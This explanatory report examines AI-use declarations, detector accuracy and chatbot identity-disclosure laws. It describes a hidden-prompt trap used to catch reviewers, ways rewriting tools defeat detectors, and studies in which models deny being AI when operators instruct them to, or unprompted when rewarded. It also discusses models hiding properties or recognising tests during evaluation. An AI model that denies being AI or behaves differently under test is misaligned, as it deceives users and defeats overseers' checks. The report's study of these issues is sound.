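# Which AI Rules Become Self-Report When AI Can No Longer Be Detected

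## What does it mean for an AI rule to rest on self-report?

Rules about AI often require someone to tell the truth about it. Authors must say whether a chatbot helped with a paper, companies must say how they tested a model, and in some places a chatbot must disclose that it is one. How well these rules work depends on whether anyone else can detect a false statement. As AI output becomes harder to tell from human work and models get better at recognising tests, outsiders detect false statements less often, and more of these rules depend on the word of whoever they bind.

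Medical journals have a rule of this kind. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) added a section on AI to its recommendations in January 2026. Its guidance for authors, *Use of AI by Authors*, recommends that journals require everyone who submits a paper to disclose whether they used tools such as chatbots or image generators to produce it. Those who did should describe how in both the cover letter and the paper. Failing to disclose AI use can count as misconduct.

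Suppose an author had a chatbot draft the discussion section and doesn't disclose it. The committee's companion guidance, *Editors’ Role in Ensuring Responsible Use of AI*, tells editors to ask about AI use, but warns that authors may not disclose it even then. The editor can also run the paper through a detector, which is software that estimates whether AI made a text, image or recording. Because detectors make mistakes, *From Detection to Disclosure* (Zhou and Soulière, 2025) advises treating their results as hints. It suggests writing to the authors in a neutral tone, noting that features of the manuscript are consistent with AI assistance, and asking for clarification. It advises against rejecting a paper on suspicion alone. An editor may still reject the paper if the answer is unsatisfactory, but has very little to act on if the author flatly and plausibly denies using AI.

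The author's declaration is what this report calls a *self-report*, a statement by the regulated person, company or model about its own conduct, used as the main evidence of compliance. *Outside detection* means finding a breach from evidence that the regulated party does not control. An *honour system* imposes a duty but is unlikely to expose false self-reports. Some self-reports are not part of an honour system. For example, a company that publishes test results is reporting on itself, but if an independent laboratory can repeat the tests, a false figure would probably be exposed. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a proposal for governing AI output in high-loss fields, argues that nobody can enforce a disclosure requirement without such a check.

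### Whose word is it?

Authors, students and peer reviewers mostly work alone, on machines the enforcer never sees. In *From Policing Provenance to Designing for Evidence*, a review of research and university policy, Ansari (2026) argues that universities can no longer say with confidence whether a human produced a given piece of student work. This uncertainty also hurts honest people. Many journals forbid reviewers to use AI at all, and *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026) points out that a reviewer who used it cannot say so without admitting a breach, while a reviewer who did not use it has no way to show that.

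California's SB 53, a 2025 law, requires large developers of the most capable AI models to publish a safety framework and follow it. The advocacy group ARI objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement has to wait for press reports, whistleblowers or the suspicions of the state's attorney general. These are limited ways to discover a company's violations, but an author working alone at a laptop doesn't have even these outside checks.

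Laws elsewhere similarly rely on what companies report about themselves. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) reviews laws, bills, guidance and strategies in jurisdictions without a leading AI developer, including the European Union. Of 136 provisions on evaluating AI, 90 mention self-assessment and 30 allow an independent third party (some allow either). Of 127 prohibitions, 56 percent do not specify who would detect a breach. Only 14 percent of the rest, or about eight prohibitions, name a monitor other than the regulated party. These figures cover only what the texts specify, and police may well uncover a breach of a criminal statute that never mentions monitoring.

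If a company cryptographically signs a safety document, the signature can show that nobody has altered the document since, but checking whether its figures were right when it was signed takes outside validation. *AI Governance Needs ISO-like Interoperability Protocols, Not Just Laws* (2026) draws this distinction between a record's integrity and its truthfulness.

A model can also report on itself. It does this directly when it answers a user who asks whether it is human, or when an agent (an AI system that takes actions on someone's behalf) summarises what it has done. Its behaviour under test is also a kind of statement, because evaluators infer from it how the model will behave elsewhere. Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that a model that hides a property during an evaluation leaves the same behavioural record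 as a model that never had it. A model's self-report is false if its output misrepresents its conduct, whatever the cause, so calling it false doesn't require a theory of machine intentions.

One self-report can also depend on another. Seth and Sankarapu distinguish what satisfies a statute from what an independent verifier could check, and note that a developer may be able to satisfy the statute through self-attestation. A regulator might then be reading a company's account of how a model behaved in a test that the model had recognised as a test. The regulator would be misled if the account was false, or if the model behaved differently because it knew it was being tested.

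### Four questions to ask of a rule

Four questions bring out how far a rule depends on self-report:

1. What fact triggers the duty?
2. Who can observe that fact?
3. What evidence would remain if the regulated party lied?
4. What happens to a liar who is caught?

Using AI to produce a paper triggers a journal's declaration requirement, though venues disagree about how much use counts. Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia (2026) report in *Policy-Conditioned AI-Use Detection* that, among the big machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS exempts grammar suggestions from any documentation, while ICLR requires authors to declare every use of a language model. Only the author and perhaps a co-author can observe whether AI was used. The AI company may hold logs, but an editor ordinarily has no way to see them.

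If an author lies about using AI, the only other evidence is the manuscript, where AI use shows mainly when the author has been careless. Times Higher Education's *We must set the rules for AI use in scientific writing* describes a paper in the journal *Surfaces and Interfaces* whose introduction began with a chatbot's stock reply, "Certainly, here is a possible introduction for your topic." The publisher has since retracted it, citing suspected undisclosed AI use along with duplicated text and images. ICLR rejects papers that make extensive undisclosed use of language models, but for its 2026 conference it said it would act only where a senior reviewer found concrete evidence, such as invented references. Invented references already break its ethics code, whether or not AI wrote them. So in practice the conference can punish bad content far more easily than a false declaration, and an author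 who hides AI use but checks the references is fairly safe.

Under Polar Research's *LLMs (such as ChatGPT) and other artificial intelligence tools*, the journal will drop an accepted paper if it discovers a breach before publication, and retract the article if it discovers one afterwards. The answer to the fourth question is therefore a severe penalty, but because the answer to the third is "usually nothing", the declaration is an honour system for any author who takes some care.

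For its 2026 meeting, ICML, another large machine-learning conference, let reviewers state a preference between a policy that banned language models and one that allowed limited help from them. For reviewers under the ban, the trigger was any use of a language model in reviewing. As with the journal, only the reviewer could observe this directly, but the organisers controlled the PDF of the paper, which the reviewer had to handle. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes how the organisers drew two phrases at random for each paper from a dictionary of 170,000. They then hid in the PDF an instruction, invisible to a human reader, for any language model to include both phrases in the review. The chance of drawing a given pair was below one in ten billion, so a review that contained the right pair was strong evidence that the reviewer had used a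 language model. Most models followed the instruction more than 80 percent of the time, and a person checked every flagged review.

The organisers caught 506 reviewers using AI after agreeing not to. The organisers deleted the 795 reviews involved, about 1 percent of the total, and rejected 497 papers belonging to 398 of the reviewers, who had been required to review in order to submit their own work. They also removed 51 reviewers from the pool for using AI in more than half of their reviews.

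The two rules have much the same trigger, the same sole observer and comparably harsh penalties, but they differ in what evidence remains when someone lies. Even at ICML, the evidence covered only part of the rule. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that the trick is easy to get around and may catch only the most careless reviewers, who fed the PDF to a model and pasted the output. The rule still depended on the honesty of reviewers who rewrote the output in their own words. It is therefore safer to ask which breaches of a rule outsiders can detect than whether the rule as a whole is detectable.

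### Why nobody announces the change

A rule can lose its outside detection even if its wording stays the same. The ICMJE's text would read the same if detectors were perfect, and people keep submitting forms with the boxes ticked. *Flow-by-Flow* describes something similar in institutions whose reviewers have more to check than they can manage. The reviewers keep approving at the usual rate, so the institution appears to function from outside, though only the formal approvals continue.

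The obvious place to look for trouble is the number of recorded breaches, and that number is hard to read. Say a rule covers *N* papers, a share *v* of them break it, and each breach has a chance *d* of coming to light. Leaving false accusations aside, the expected count is

recorded breaches = *N* × *v* × *d*

A journal that handles 1,000 papers and records five breaches may have five dishonest authors and perfect detection, or 500 dishonest authors and a 1 percent chance of catching each. As *d* approaches zero, so does the number of recorded breaches, whatever authors are doing, so a journal's record improves as its detection fails. For example, without the hidden phrases, ICML would presumably have caught few of the 506 reviewers, and perhaps none.

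Counts of self-reports have the same defect. Few declarations of AI use could mean few users or many who don't declare it. *When disclosure rules are not enough* (Mirończuk, 2026) cites research that found declarations in about 0.1 percent of published articles, while statistical signs pointed to much wider use. Schwab and colleagues similarly warn against using the number of serious AI incidents that companies report as a measure of how many occur, because most of the reporting duties leave the trigger or the deadline undefined. Interpreting a low count requires a separate estimate of *d*, for instance from planted test cases, and most rules come with no such estimate.

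### Detection lost, and detection that never existed

Some rules could once be checked by outside detection, but that is becoming harder. Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia observe that asking whether a machine wrote a text made sense when such text was rare and could be told apart from ordinary scholarly prose. One response in Open Library of Humanities' *AI Policy Editorial Consultation Report* (2026) describes AI-generated submissions as becoming impossible to detect.

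Other rules have always rested on self-report. Many venues forbid reviewers to paste a confidential manuscript into a consumer chatbot. A reviewer who does so and then writes the whole review unaided has broken the rule, but the review contains no trace of it. A better detector would not help. Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia note that it would rate a review as more suspicious than this one if the reviewer wrote it and then had a model correct the English, which most venues permit.

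The journal declaration falls somewhere in between. Science Editor (2023) published guidance saying that detection tools were becoming available, but that until journals could apply them widely, they would have to rely on authors to disclose AI use. The duty began as an honour system that its drafters apparently expected to be temporary. A later article in the same magazine, *Undeclared AI-Assisted Academic Writing as a Form of Research Misconduct*, still finds that detection software is often not reliable enough.

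A better detector could in principle repair a rule that has lost its means of detection, but if AI use was never detectable, the enforcer needs evidence it has not held before. Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia set out four levels of such evidence: the text alone, the text with a structured declaration, the text with records of its origin and of approved tools, and a working process that the venue has largely observed. NeurIPS has moved towards the third level by allowing reviewers to use only a language model that the conference has approved, and only on certain papers, so that permitted use can leave a log, though use of any other chatbot still leaves none.

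### What a self-report is still good for

A declaration nobody can check is still useful, partly because it creates liability. Under SB 53, a large developer faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation for making false statements that the law prohibits or for failing to follow its own published framework. If an employee later leaks test results that contradict a published statement, the dispute is about a specific falsehood rather than about good practice. The ICML rejections relied on a similar commitment. The organisers took action only against reviewers who had explicitly agreed to the ban, and the 497 rejections probably would not have stood up without that agreement.

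Declarations also tell people what the norm is. Many authors don't want to deceive anyone but don't know whether using AI to polish a paragraph counts, so Zhou and Soulière want submission systems to ask about AI use directly and journals to publish examples of acceptable use. Honest declarations help readers too. Villegas Bravo (2024) argues in *Demystifying Generative AI Disclosures* that labels on AI-made content alert audiences and leave a trail for people who later need to enforce their rights, such as someone suing over a defamatory video. A detailed declaration also gives an enforcer more to check, because a false account of which tool did what, and at which stage, can contradict the finished work in a way that a bare "no" cannot.

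The liability argument seems strongest for companies, which have employees, internal documents and something to lose in court. It is weaker for a lone author, because evidence contradicting a lie may never emerge. The argument from norms depends on how honest people are when a false report is unlikely to be caught, and on what they lose by being honest. The second gives some reason for worry. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* cites a finding that disclosing AI use lowered a manuscript's perceived quality by 0.32 points, and predicts that researchers will do the minimum to comply as long as compliance is punished.

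## How well can people and software tell AI work from human work?

In the formula for recorded breaches, *d* is the chance that a breach is discovered. For rules about AI use, *d* depends largely on whether someone who sees only the finished work, or only the conversation, can tell that AI produced it. People are mostly poor at this. Software does much better on unedited chatbot text, but its performance drops sharply once someone has reworked the text.

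### People

*Is it Cake or is it AI?* (Ramos, 2026) reviews 30 studies from 2025 and 2026 that asked people to tell AI-made content from human work. In most of them, accuracy was close to the 50 percent expected from guessing. Text was the hardest medium, with only two of 24 results clearly above chance. Experience with the kind of writing being judged didn't help much. For example, 63 university lecturers recognised 57 percent of AI-written academic excerpts and 64 percent of human ones, and 17 readers of medical school applications got 56 percent right.

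The review probably slightly understates how well people can detect AI work. Ramos calculated margins of error from the number of judges, and many studies had fewer than ten, so even a very good result might not count as better than chance. In one study, the two raters of applications to a physical therapy course spotted AI-written personal statements with 97 and 99 percent accuracy. Some practised readers may be good at this, but two people are too few to show it.

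People may fail to tell AI text from human text because the two no longer differ, or because they differ in ways people don't notice. Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond pass or fail*, tried to separate these explanations in experiments with 3,824 people. Each judge read a short story about something like a lie or a misunderstanding, then two answers to a question about it, one by a person and one by a GPT model. The researchers measured performance with *d′*, a standard index of how well judges tell two things apart, on which zero means guessing. *d′* fell from 1.36 for GPT-4 to 0.77 for GPT-5 when judges had to pick out the AI answer, and from 1.10 to 0.27 when they had to pick out the human one.

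But the human and AI answers still differed. A simple statistical model that used features such as length, typos and punctuation identified the source with 98.3 percent accuracy for GPT-4 and 92.5 percent for GPT-5. GPT-5 also identified the source much better than people did, with a *d′* of about 2. So at least for short, unedited answers, most of the evidence was still in the text, but people missed it.

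**Conversation.** In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024), participants chatted for five minutes with either a person or a machine. They judged GPT-4 to be human 54 percent of the time and real people to be human 67 percent of the time. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025), judges talked to a person and a model at the same time and chose which was human. When the models were instructed to adopt a humanlike persona, judges chose GPT-4.5 over the person 73 percent of the time and Llama 3.1 over the person 56 percent of the time. They chose GPT-4o, one of the baselines, 21 percent of the time.

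Yet the *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), cites a five-minute test in which people took the same GPT-4o for human 77 percent of the time. The gap between 21 and 77 percent suggests that the result depends heavily on the set-up, including the persona the operator gives the model and what the judge can compare it with. The operator controls the persona, which is a problem for any rule that binds the operator. The models tested are now old, and I don't expect current ones to be easier to spot.

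Judges in these tests also knew that they might be talking to a machine. In a small experiment with 21 women that Ramos includes, accuracy was 85 percent when participants were warned that their partner might be a chatbot and 52 percent without a warning. A customer who has no reason to suspect a chatbot is in the same position as a participant without a warning.

How well people can spot AI-generated images depends heavily on which model made them. *Can You Trust What You See?* (Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef, 2026) tested 136 lay people on pictures like those in small legal disputes, such as dented cars and spoiled food. Each person saw 20 pictures, half of them real and half from six image generators. Overall accuracy was 64.8 percent. People caught 93 percent of the fakes from the weakest generator, Qwen-Image-Plus, but only 51.0 percent from Flux-2-Max and 48.5 percent from Gemini-3-Pro-Image.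 They also mistook 35.8 percent of the real photographs for fakes, including about half of the real receipts. *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (Pavão, 2025) reports a similar result with portraits from Midjourney v7. Its 165 participants averaged 54 percent over 233 sessions, although Pavão had deliberately picked the most convincing fakes.

**Voice and video.** People are best at detecting AI in voice recordings, and all three voice studies that Ramos found reported above-chance accuracy. In one, 36 Korean listeners got 75.4 percent right. Bengio and colleagues cite another of the three, with 294 listeners, which found that people mistook a cloned voice for the real speaker 80 percent of the time. These findings can both be true because recognizing a speaker is a different task from judging whether a machine made the voice. There is less evidence on video. In a 2022 experiment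 that Bengio and colleagues cite, people spotted 10.7 percent of AI-generated videos without a warning label and 21.6 percent with one.

### How a detector decides

A detector gives each text a score and flags the text if the score reaches a threshold. Some detectors base the score on how predictable the words are to a language model, because AI text tends to use more predictable words than human text. Others are classifiers trained on many labelled examples of AI and human text. Both kinds use only the text, whereas a watermark or provenance record works only if someone has added it.

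A detector's *detection rate* is the share of AI texts that score above its threshold, and its *false positive rate* is the share of human texts that do. Because the scores of human and AI texts overlap, a higher threshold wrongly flags fewer human writers but misses more AI text. Either rate means little without the other, since a detector that flagged every text would have a detection rate of 100 percent and a false positive rate of 100 percent.

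Shill and Nandi (2026), in *Attacking Only Half the Data*, set each detector's threshold in a common way, at the score that only 1 percent of a set of human documents exceeded. They then checked the thresholds on human documents they had held back. Across nine detectors, the thresholds flagged 1.1 percent of these documents in one collection and 0.9 percent in the other, close to the target. The thresholds didn't always work on short texts. When they cut documents to 50 words, one detector's detection rate fell from 72 to 32 percent, and another detector flagged 61 percent of the human texts.

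### Unaltered text and rewritten text

On unaltered text, the best detectors are very good. *Synthetic Sources?* (Allaham and Diakopoulos, 2026) tested two commercial products, Pangram and GPTZero, on 200 human texts and 200 AI texts and found no errors. The researchers then tested them on 105 articles from seven websites that journalists had reported as publishing AI-made content, and each product classed about 30 percent of the articles as human. The researchers assumed that AI had written all 105 but couldn't confirm it, so some of these apparent misses may be correct. But the two products disagreed on 19 articles, so one of them must have been wrong about each.

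Three other studies show more directly what rewriting does:

- Perrone and Romano (2026), in *ARB*, started from 1,800 human texts and had four small open models produce matched versions of each. They ran five published detectors at a 1 percent false positive rate.
- Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, used 642 published abstracts and AI versions of them. They scored these with Pangram and GPTZero, and counted a score of 0.5 or more as a flag.
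- Wang, Zhu and Chen (2026), in *Humanized but Still True?*, had AI models, some of them from 2026, rewrite 92 passages of US government prose. They compared five detectors at a 5 percent false positive rate.

| Text | Share flagged as AI | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered AI text | 91–94% (best two detectors) | Perrone and Romano |
| AI text that the same model rewrote | 78–83% (same two) | Perrone and Romano |
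| Human drafts that AI rewrote | 15–31% (same two) | Perrone and Romano |
| Abstracts that AI wrote from the article | 84–97% | Karr and colleagues |
| Human abstracts that AI lightly edited | 38–80% | Karr and colleagues |
| AI versions after a commercial rewriting tool | 4% or less | Karr and colleagues |
| Government prose that AI rewrote | 4–73% | Wang and colleagues |

The wide range in the last row comes from one detector that caught 73 percent, while the other four caught less than 8 percent each. At a threshold of 0.5, that same detector labeled 24 percent of the human originals as AI. A good result for one product is therefore little evidence that another works well. The studies also disagree about human writing that AI has edited, probably in part because they used different detectors and thresholds.

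It isn't obvious that a detector should flag a human draft that AI has polished. Dycke, Sakharova and colleagues (2026), in *'Your AI Text is not Mine'*, recorded every edit while 99 people wrote more than 350 texts, most of them with AI help. Whether a text counted as AI-generated depended on the definition, for instance on what share of the words had to come from the model. Detectors often did well under some definitions and badly under others. Under the conference policies described earlier, flagging a paper in which AI had only corrected the grammar would be right for ICLR but a false alarm for NeurIPS.

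Detectors can also miss text that nobody has rewritten. *Base Models Look Human To AI Detectors* (Xu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) compared the assistant version of Llama-3-8B with its base model, the version that has not yet been trained to be an assistant. On average, GPTZero gave the base model's text a 96.7 percent probability of human authorship and the assistant's text 30.3 percent. Pangram gave them 98.8 and 17.1 percent. The researchers conclude that current detectors mostly pick up traces of assistant training rather than anything common to all machine text.

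Software that checks images can also mistake fakes for real photographs. Tan and colleagues tested four general-purpose AI models on their images. None labeled a real photograph as fake, but on average they caught only 5.9 percent of the fakes from Gemini-3-Pro-Image. Bengio and colleagues cite a finding that deepfake detectors do about 50 percent worse on fakes in circulation than on the standard test sets.

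### What a flag proves about one person

Suppose a university runs 1,000 essays, 200 written by AI and 800 by students, through a detector with a false positive rate of 1 percent. If the detection rate is 92 percent, about that of the best detectors on unaltered text, the university catches 184 AI essays, misses 16, and wrongly accuses 8 students.

Now suppose the students have had their essays reworked and the detection rate is 20 percent. The university catches 40 AI essays and misses 160, and it still wrongly accuses 8 students, because the false positive rate depends only on the human essays. The chance that a flagged essay really is AI work is

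*p* × *d* / (*p* × *d* + (1 − *p*) × *f*)

where *p* is the share of essays that AI wrote, *d* is the detection rate and *f* is the false positive rate. This gives 96 percent in the first case (184 of 192 flags) and 83 percent in the second (40 of 48). If AI wrote only 20 of the 1,000 essays, a detection rate of 20 percent would mean 4 correct flags and about 10 false ones, so most of the accused would be innocent. The detector's output would look the same to a student's examiner in all three cases, and the university doesn't know *p* or *d* for its own students.

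It may not know *f* well either. Finding no errors in 200 human texts is good evidence that false positives are rare, but by the usual statistical rule of thumb, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.5 percent. Errors may also be more common for some writers. Karr and colleagues found that Pangram flagged none of the abstracts from 2013 to 2015, but 2.1 percent of chemistry abstracts and 26.6 percent of theology abstracts from 2023 to 2025. Some of those theologians may well have used AI. But higher scores were also associated with long words and academic vocabulary. A student who naturally writes that way could be flagged repeatedly, in which case a second flag would add much less evidence than it seems to.

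The hidden phrases at ICML were much stronger evidence than a detector score, because a chance match was almost impossible and anyone could check for one. An accused student can't check or rebut a detector score in the same way. Karr and colleagues conclude that a score should never be the only evidence of misconduct, and the arithmetic supports that conclusion.

### Why the same scores can still measure a population

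Estimating how much AI text there is in a large collection is easier, because nobody has to know which texts the detector got wrong. If a share *r* of the texts is flagged, then

*p* = (*r* − *f*) / (*d* − *f*)

In the first university example, the detector flags 192 essays, or 19.2 percent. Subtracting the 1 percent false positive rate and dividing by 0.91 gives the true share of 20 percent. The 8 false accusations would be serious for the students involved, but they change the estimated share only slightly.

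The method works even with a weak detector, as long as the estimate of its detection rate, *d*, is right. In the second example, the detector flags 4.8 percent of essays, and the true detection rate of 20 percent again gives the right answer. If the university still used 92 percent, it would conclude that AI had written about 4 percent of the essays. Rewriting can therefore make AI use seem to fall when it hasn't.

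Allaham and Diakopoulos handled this by treating their estimate as a minimum. They collected the web pages that four AI search engines cited in answers about politics, health and the environment, and ran 19,154 of them through Pangram, which classed about 16 percent as AI-generated. If Pangram missed AI pages at the same rate as in their test on the 105 articles, and almost never classed human pages as AI-generated, the true share would be about 23 percent. The estimate is useful for studying search engines, but it wouldn't justify accusing any particular website.

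### Who escapes detection

Most of these rates are averages that hide a large difference between people who try to avoid detection and people who don't. Karr and colleagues found that the two products flagged 38 to 80 percent of abstracts that AI had only lightly edited, but 4 percent or less of the AI versions that had gone through a commercial rewriting tool. An author who uses AI to tidy their own prose, which may be allowed, is much more likely to be flagged than one who disguises AI text with a rewriting tool.

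Suppose that 100 of the 200 students in the example paste in a chatbot's essay unchanged, and the other 100 use a tool that cuts the detection rate to 4 percent. The university catches 92 of the first group and 4 of the second. It also wrongly accuses 8 students who used no AI, twice the number of careful cheats it catches. A declaration of AI use has the same weakness, since a student willing to sign a false one also has a reason to hide the evidence.

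## Can a law make a chatbot say it is an AI?

Someone who suspects they are talking to a chatbot can ask it, which an essay marker can't do. Lawmakers in the EU and the United States want that person to get a true answer, or a notice that makes the question unnecessary. But their laws bind different parties, which affects how much anyone else can check.

### Who owes the duty

Article 50(1) of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, binds the *provider*, the company that supplies an AI system, but not the *deployer*, the person or organisation that uses it professionally. According to the European Commission's *Article 50*, providers must design systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious to a reasonably observant person. Systems that the law authorises for investigating crime are exempt.

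A company also counts as a provider if it has someone else build a chatbot and then launches it under its own name, as the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explains. So a bank can't escape the duty by hiring a developer. National market surveillance authorities do most of the enforcement, with fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover. The EU's AI Office is involved mainly where one company supplies both the chatbot and the model behind it.

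In guidelines from July 2026, the European Commission (2026) sets a strict standard for telling people they are dealing with an AI. One prominent notice before the first exchange is usually enough, but a line in the terms and conditions or the word "assistant" is not. The exception for obvious cases applies only where there is almost no doubt that the system is an AI. The system must also say it is an AI whenever someone asks about its nature, and an agent that books or negotiates for someone must disclose whom it acts for.

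California's BOT Act, in force since July 2019, binds whoever uses the bot, but it is much narrower. *Business and Professions Code section 17941* applies only if that person intends to mislead someone about the bot's artificial identity, so as to deceive them about the content of the message, in order to sell something or influence a vote. The law doesn't cover a bot that just befriends people. Perkins Coie, a law firm, notes that the act gives victims no right to sue, though the state's attorney general can seek up to $2,500 per violation. The legislature expected enforcement to cost tens of thousands of dollars, which ABTL (2019), an association of trial lawyers, took to mean less than one full-time attorney a year.

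A 2025 California bill, AB 410, would have gone much further. It would have required every bot to identify itself before any interaction and answer truthfully when asked, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 410 (Wilson)*. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 410* (2025) shows that the bill stalled in committee that August.

Twelve US states have also passed laws on companion chatbots, most of them aimed at bots that keep up a humanlike relationship with a user over many conversations. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026) report in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* that all twelve require providers to tell users clearly that they are talking to an AI. The laws of New York, California and Hawaii are in force, and the other nine take effect in 2027. Washington's is the strictest because providers must stop a bot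 from expressly telling any user that it is human, while several other states require this only for minors. All the laws except Hawaii's exempt business chatbots, so they usually don't cover customer-service bots. Mills (2026) notes in *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules* that New York leaves enforcement to its attorney general, while California lets private individuals sue.

### What models answer when people ask

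In June, the UK government's AI Security Institute published *RealityTest* (2026), a study of how people ask this question and what models reply. Its researchers gave 784 people from 49 countries short scenarios, such as a chat with customer service or a dating match, and asked what they would say to find out whether the other party was human. This produced 3,152 written and spoken queries in five languages. Only 31 percent were direct questions. Another 18 percent were about the other party's life ("Are you married?"), 11 percent were requests for something like a video call, and 3 percent were tricks such as demanding a pancake recipe. The remaining 37 percent contained no explicit probe, though some of these came from people who had misunderstood the task.

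The researchers then put the direct questions to 17 text models and 6 speech models. Each model played a role, such as a bank's customer-service agent, and had no instruction about disclosure. Another model graded each reply as a disclosure, an evasion or a claim to be human. Disclosure rates ranged from 8 to 92 percent among text models and from 10 to 57 percent among speech models. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest rate of the text models, while GPT-5.1 reached 86 percent and the older GPT-4o only 13. The wording of the question explained more of the variation among text replies (26 percent) than the choice of model did (18 percent), so the same bot may disclose to one customer but not to another who asks differently.

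These results are for models that nobody had told to lie. An operator gives a model its instructions in a *system prompt*, which the model receives before the conversation and the customer usually doesn't see. When *RealityTest* added "Never say you are AI" to the system prompts of the three best text models and the three best speech models, disclosure fell to between 3 and 27 percent. *Disclosure by Design* (Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues, 2026), an earlier study from the same institute, found much the same with six other text models.

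| Operator's instructions | *RealityTest*, six best models | Gausen and colleagues, six text models |
|---|---|---|
| No role, or "helpful assistant" | 75–91% | Almost 100% for most |
| A role or persona | 52–78% | Under 50% for most |
| Conceal being an AI | 3–27% | Below 1.5% |

Some models hide that they are AI even when no one tells them to. In *Is This a Bot?*, Wynne tested eight flagship models as agents on IsThisABotBench, a 2026 benchmark. All eight hid that they were AI when an operator instructed them to. Seven also claimed to be human when the task rewarded it and they had no instructions about disclosure.

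In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, a study of romance scams, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) instructed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to keep up a human persona, then asked each one five blunt questions, such as "Are you a bot?", 20 times over. No model disclosed that it was an AI in any of the 300 attempts. In a separate trial, 22 volunteers texted for a week with two partners, without knowing that one was an AI. At the end, 46 percent agreed to install a harmless app that the AI recommended, compared with 18 percent for the human partner. One volunteer asked whether the partner was using AI to reply, and believed him when he said he was typing between work projects. The sample was small and came mostly from a university, so the 46 percent shouldn't be taken as an estimate for real victims.

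### Why a denial is worth so little

The operator who writes a bot's instructions usually has the most reason to hide that it is a bot. So when the bot denies being an AI, the customer is getting the operator's self-report.

Suppose half of a company's chat agents are bots, and that a bot, when asked, either admits to being one or claims to be human. If the bots admit it 92 percent of the time, an agent who claims to be human has only about a 7 percent chance of being a bot. If the operator has added a line to the system prompt that cuts disclosure to 3 percent, the chance is 49 percent, and the customer has learned almost nothing by asking. The customer can't tell which case applies without seeing the system prompt. An admission is still good evidence, because few human agents would pretend to be a machine.

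Instructions can also make a model more likely to disclose that it is an AI. *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas* (Diep, 2025) tested sixteen open-weight models (models whose files anyone can download) by asking where their expertise came from. The models acknowledged being AI in more than 99 percent of replies under neutral instructions, but in only 36 percent when given a professional persona. For a neurosurgeon persona, adding the line "If asked about your true nature, answer honestly" raised the figure from 23 to 67 percent. A company that wants to comply can use such instructions, but compliance then depends on what the company chooses to write.

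### A company the regulator can find

Suppose a phone company replaces its chat staff with a model called "Marcus" and shows no notice. The EU duty applies because a machine is answering. The company knows this, but most of its customers don't, because people are poor at spotting AI in conversation. So far this looks like the journal author's declaration.

A regulator can open a company's chat as a customer, check whether an AI notice appears, ask whether it is talking to a human, and keep a transcript that the company can't alter. The EU's general law on market surveillance already lets authorities obtain product samples under a cover identity. The transcript won't prove that a machine wrote the replies, but the regulator knows which company to ask for staff rotas, software contracts and usage records. A false story would have to match all of these records, and employees who knew the truth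 would have to keep quiet.

One test chat isn't enough, because disclosure varies so much with the wording. If a bot admits to being an AI half the time, a single question will miss the problem half the time, but ten independent attempts would almost certainly expose it. Even a bot that discloses 92 percent of the time would have about a 57 percent chance of failing at least once in ten attempts. Regulators would therefore need to decide how many failures to accept, which neither the article nor the guidelines specify.

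Pennsylvania has used this method to sue under a different law, its medical licensing rules. New Hampshire Public Radio's *Pennsylvania sues Character.AI over claims chatbot posed as doctor* (2026) reports that a state investigator told "Emilie", a character on the companion platform Character.AI, about feeling sad and empty. According to the lawsuit, the bot claimed to be a psychiatrist licensed in Pennsylvania and gave a fake licence number. The company said that every chat carries a prominent disclaimer that characters aren't real people. The Next Web argues that a bot labelled as an AI character could satisfy the EU's disclosure duty while still claiming to be a psychiatrist. If so, a test purchase can reveal a false claim like this one without revealing a breach of the disclosure duty.

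As of early December 2026, there appears to have been no public enforcement action under Article 50(1), the BOT Act or the disclosure provisions of the companion laws. That isn't surprising for Article 50(1), which is four months old, but the BOT Act is seven years old, and its lack of enforcement is as hard to interpret as any other low count of breaches. State attorneys general have been active, but the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2026) observes that they rely on existing consumer-protection and licensing law. Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that Kentucky brought the first state action against an AI chatbot this year, suing Character.AI. Levy's *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (2026) reports that eight states sued OpenAI in October over harm to children and dangerous medical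 advice.

Even if regulators can find the company, a penalty may have little effect on it. Character.AI's owner is now in bankruptcy proceedings, where 40 attorneys general have asked for user protections in any sale, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026).

### An operator nobody knows about

Investigators can't use a test purchase to check covert accounts on a public forum, because there is no shop to visit. A 2025 case shows how much then depends on what the operator says.

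Over about four months, researchers at the University of Zurich posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change their mind. Some comments were posted under invented identities, such as a rape survivor and a Black man critical of Black Lives Matter. The forum forbids undisclosed AI comments. The team used both commercial models and an open-weight one, and in one prompt it falsely told the model that the forum's users had given informed consent, which the model had no way to check.

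The experiment became known because the researchers reported it. In March 2025, after they had finished collecting data, they wrote to the forum's moderators, who told its members in late April. Reddit had already removed some of the accounts, but this hadn't exposed the experiment. The researchers wrote in their draft paper that users had never raised the concern that AI might be writing the comments. They had a reason to disclose the experiment because they hoped to publish, but someone using the same method to sell a product or swing an election would have every reason to hide it.

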